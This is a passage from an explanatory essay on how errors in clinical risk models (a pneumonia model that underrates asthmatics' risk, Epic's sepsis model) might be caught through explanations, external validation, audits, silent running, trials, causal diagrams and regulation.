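| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the flawed model only when they knew about the possible signals and were shown concept activation explanations. Among people who didn't know about the signals, explanations lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3. This suggests some doubt, but a reviewer who gives a 3 has not stopped the model from being deployed.

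*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score different types of explanation on this task. Even when a type of explanation scores well, a person looking at the explanations might not notice the problem.

Asthma should be easier to find than a tag or a blur in an image, because hospital records already have a column for it. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) make the same point about hospital records in general, since a doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say their findings may not apply to other kinds of data. Unrecorded care is the closest equivalent of the blur in hospital records, and no chart of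 the recorded variables can show it.

### Clinicians who see biased predictions

Clinicians might also notice a bad model while using it, especially if each prediction comes with an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

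Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

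Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

When the AI's predictions were biased, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have had no effect, or may have reversed more than half of the accuracy loss from the biased predictions. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would be less accurate than with no AI.

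The test was hard partly because clinicians saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice that age explained them all. The heatmaps also showed the rule only indirectly, through bone density, so clinicians had to work out that thin bones meant old age. A risk curve that jumped at age 80 would make the rule much more obvious, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test interpretable models.

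Other evidence on heatmaps is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The second increase was not statistically significant.

### Testing at another hospital

External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. This kind of testing would probably have missed the asthma error. The MedisGroups records came from 78 hospitals, so the pattern was unlikely to be specific to one hospital, and another hospital would probably have treated asthmatics in much the same way.

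In the hypothetical hospital, the learned model predicts that 8% of asthmatics will die, and the corrected model predicts 20%, their death rate at home. This is how the two predictions would compare with the outcomes in different tests:

| Test | Asthmatics who die | More accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from the same hospital | 8% | Learned |
| Another hospital with the same care | 8% | Learned |
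| Another hospital that sends half of its asthmatics to intensive care and half home | 14% | Neither |
| A hospital that sends all its asthmatics home | 20% | Corrected |

In the third row, a team that looked at asthmatics separately would find that the model predicted a death rate of 8% and the hospital recorded 14%, which would be a useful warning. So external validation is best at catching this kind of error when researchers choose hospitals that treat patients differently, but ordinary validation studies often choose hospitals for convenience.

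Testing a model at another hospital works much better for catching local artefacts. The Münster readmission model associated certain clotting times with low risk because of that hospital's old test procedure, and the association would presumably have disappeared elsewhere. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. Its accuracy should fall at a hospital that uses its scanners differently, so a test there could reveal the problem even if nobody knew the cause.

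### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known problem found by external validation was in a sepsis model from Epic, the records software company. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of about 38,500 stays, so the model gave roughly 840 correct alerts and 6,100 false ones.

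*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Part of the gap arose because the teams defined sepsis differently. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment, while the Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from public health agencies. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order may be correct but too late to help.

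The first Epic model was a logistic regression, which people can easily read if they have the formula. But the model was proprietary, so outside researchers had to test it instead. A clinician reading the list of variables could have questioned the inclusion of antibiotics within minutes, whereas the Michigan results appeared three years after the release. Still, researchers had to test the model to learn how badly it performed, with an AUC of 0.63.

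Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It uses boosted trees, and each system had tuned it on its own past patients. These are the ranges across the four systems, at thresholds that catch 60% of sepsis cases:

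| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

A black-box model built from boosted trees replaced a logistic regression and predicted better at every site. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the boosted trees, because Epic also addressed the earlier problems with the model's design and allowed local tuning.

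The new version still needs local checks. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get far more alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Following that advice excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

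Even in this careful validation, Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the records showed that doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. When the new version missed a case that doctors had also missed, it was therefore scored as correct, as the sepsis model for children was.

### Subgroup audits

A subgroup audit checks whether a model works equally well for different kinds of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major deviations from that trend. They did not report an audit by diagnosis, which a team would need to examine asthmatics.

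Testing the model separately on asthmatics would still have missed the asthma error. In an additive model without pair terms, the weight on asthma shifts every asthmatic's log odds by the same amount, so an incorrect weight doesn't change their risk ranking or the AUC among them. A calibration check would be misleading, because the learned model's predicted death rate for asthmatics matches the recorded 8%, while the corrected model appears to overestimate their risk by 12 percentage points.

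An audit could catch the error if it compared treatment as well as outcomes. For each diagnosis, the hospital could check whether patients with a low predicted risk were sent to intensive care unusually often. Asthmatics would stand out, since all of them were sent there even though their predicted risk was lower than other patients'. This check would also work for a black-box model, but it requires records of who received intensive care, which the pneumonia data lack.

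### Running the model silently

In silent running, a model makes predictions for current patients, but staff don't see the predictions. This can expose practical problems that don't show up in old records. If the pneumonia model received real heart rates from hospital monitors instead of the zeros in its training data, the developers could discover the mismatch before anyone acted on its predictions.

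Silent testing also keeps a model's alerts from affecting the results of its own test. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new Epic model after hospitals had started using it, and they acknowledge that its alerts may have prompted doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Since those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. Testing both versions silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could run only the old version silently, after the new one had replaced it.

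Silent running would miss the asthma error if the team only compared predictions with outcomes, because asthmatics would still go to intensive care and 8% would still die. Comparing the model's advice with doctors' decisions would work better. With an admission threshold of 10%, following the model in the example would mean sending home every asthmatic and admitting everyone else. After 100 patients, the team would have about ten cases where doctors chose intensive care and the model's advice was to send the patient home, and all of those patients would have asthma.

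Real disagreements would be harder to interpret. With a threshold of 1% and a weight of −0.22, the asthma term changes the advice only for asthmatics whose risk would otherwise be between 1% and about 1.25%. The team might wait months to see a handful of such patients, and the pattern would be hard to spot among other disagreements.

### Randomised trials

A trial can measure what happens when a model changes decisions. Suppose the hypothetical hospital randomly assigns each patient to usual care or to the care the model recommends. The overall death rate would be 10.7% under usual care and 11.9% under the model's advice, which would send the asthmatics home.

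The trial would need about 11,000 patients per group, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The model's group would include about 1,100 asthmatics, of whom about 130 would die because of its advice. If the researchers analysed asthmatics separately, they would need only about 130 in each group, with about 15 extra deaths, but they would first need a reason to single out asthmatics.

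Doctors in a trial would probably see the model's advice and be free to ignore it. If they admitted the asthmatics anyway, the trial would show no harm. The same model might still hurt patients at a busier hospital where staff followed its advice more closely.

Trials also take a long time, and Cinà and colleagues point out that they can be expensive, unrepresentative of ordinary patients and soon out of date. For example, a trial of the first Epic model would have provided little evidence about the second, which replaced a regression with boosted trees four years later. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure the new version's effect on mortality, and they call for research on it.

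### Drawing the causes first

A team can look for treatment effects before it trains anything by drawing a causal diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow means that one variable affects another. For asthma, the diagram would include these paths:

asthma → death

asthma → intensive care → death

Asthma directly raises a pneumonia patient's risk of death, but it also leads to more intensive care, which lowers the risk. A model trained on patient records combines the two effects. Anyone who draws both paths in a causal diagram can see that sending asthmatics home would remove the protection of that care and leave the direct risk.

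The diagram can include intensive care even though the dataset doesn't, so it would have caught the asthma error if a doctor on the team had mentioned that asthmatics usually go there. Zhang, Xu and Smith recommend such diagrams for judging whether a model's important variables are plausible, but it helps to draw one before looking at the model's curves. People tend to make up a reason for a curve once they have seen it, as the Münster team noticed in themselves.

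A causal diagram includes only what the people drawing it think of, and a doctor can't think of every treatment that might connect a variable to death. A diagram also doesn't show the size of each effect, so the team can't use it to judge whether the protective path outweighs the harmful one. A GAM is useful here because it might have drawn attention to chest pain even if nobody had thought of it. The two methods work well together. Drawing the diagram first lets the doctors write down what they expect before they see the GAM's curves.

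### Whether tested performance is enough

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead of relying on explanations, and caution against requiring clinical AI to be explainable. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to earn trust, make decisions about individual patients transparent or reduce bias. Later results from Jabbour and colleagues support their doubts about explaining single predictions. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, which is what a reviewer would examine to find an error like the asthma one.

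A broader argument, from the history of medicine, is that whether doctors can explain a treatment is an unreliable guide to whether it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a doctor who rejects an accurate model because a curve looks implausible may be making the same mistake, and patients are worse off if the readable replacement is less accurate.

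This argument is strong against hand edits to puzzling bumps in an age curve, but weaker as a defence of validation on hospital records. Researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others, but they usually test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened under care that the model did not influence. Such a test has the same flaw as the training data, however many hospitals take part. The comparison with aspirin therefore supports trials of the decisions that follow from a model, but a trial large enough to find the asthma error could cause more than a hundred deaths.

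The pneumonia model accurately predicted deaths among hospital patients. Someone who prefers testing could therefore argue that the mistake would have been to use it for decisions about home treatment, for which nobody had tested it. Lasko and colleagues make a similar criticism. But the Pittsburgh researchers had already stated their assumption about home treatment, and they could see from the readable rule which patients that assumption was most likely to fail for.

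Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can use both testing and explanation, and they suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. For asthma, this early screening is the strongest argument against relying on trials alone. A doctor who reads the weight on asthma and stops the model prevents deaths that would otherwise have to occur in the trial before the problem was detected.

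### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software that counts as a medical device. According to the University of Michigan's account of the Jabbour study, FDA guidance calls for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 had exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, on conditions that include letting health professionals independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

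An additive model can meet a requirement for explanations by showing its full calculation. For a black box, developers have to add a post hoc explanation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against requiring explanations for AI devices because a substantial proportion of those the FDA has cleared or approved are black boxes.

Cinà and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act also includes transparency requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Separate European rules on medical devices already cover user training.

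A general requirement to explain predictions would not guarantee that anyone finds an error such as a model learning that asthma lowers risk. A developer could meet the requirement with a chart of the five factors that raised each patient's risk most, which would leave out asthma. Regulators could target the problem more directly by asking developers what care the training patients received, and which patients would lose that care if hospitals followed the model.
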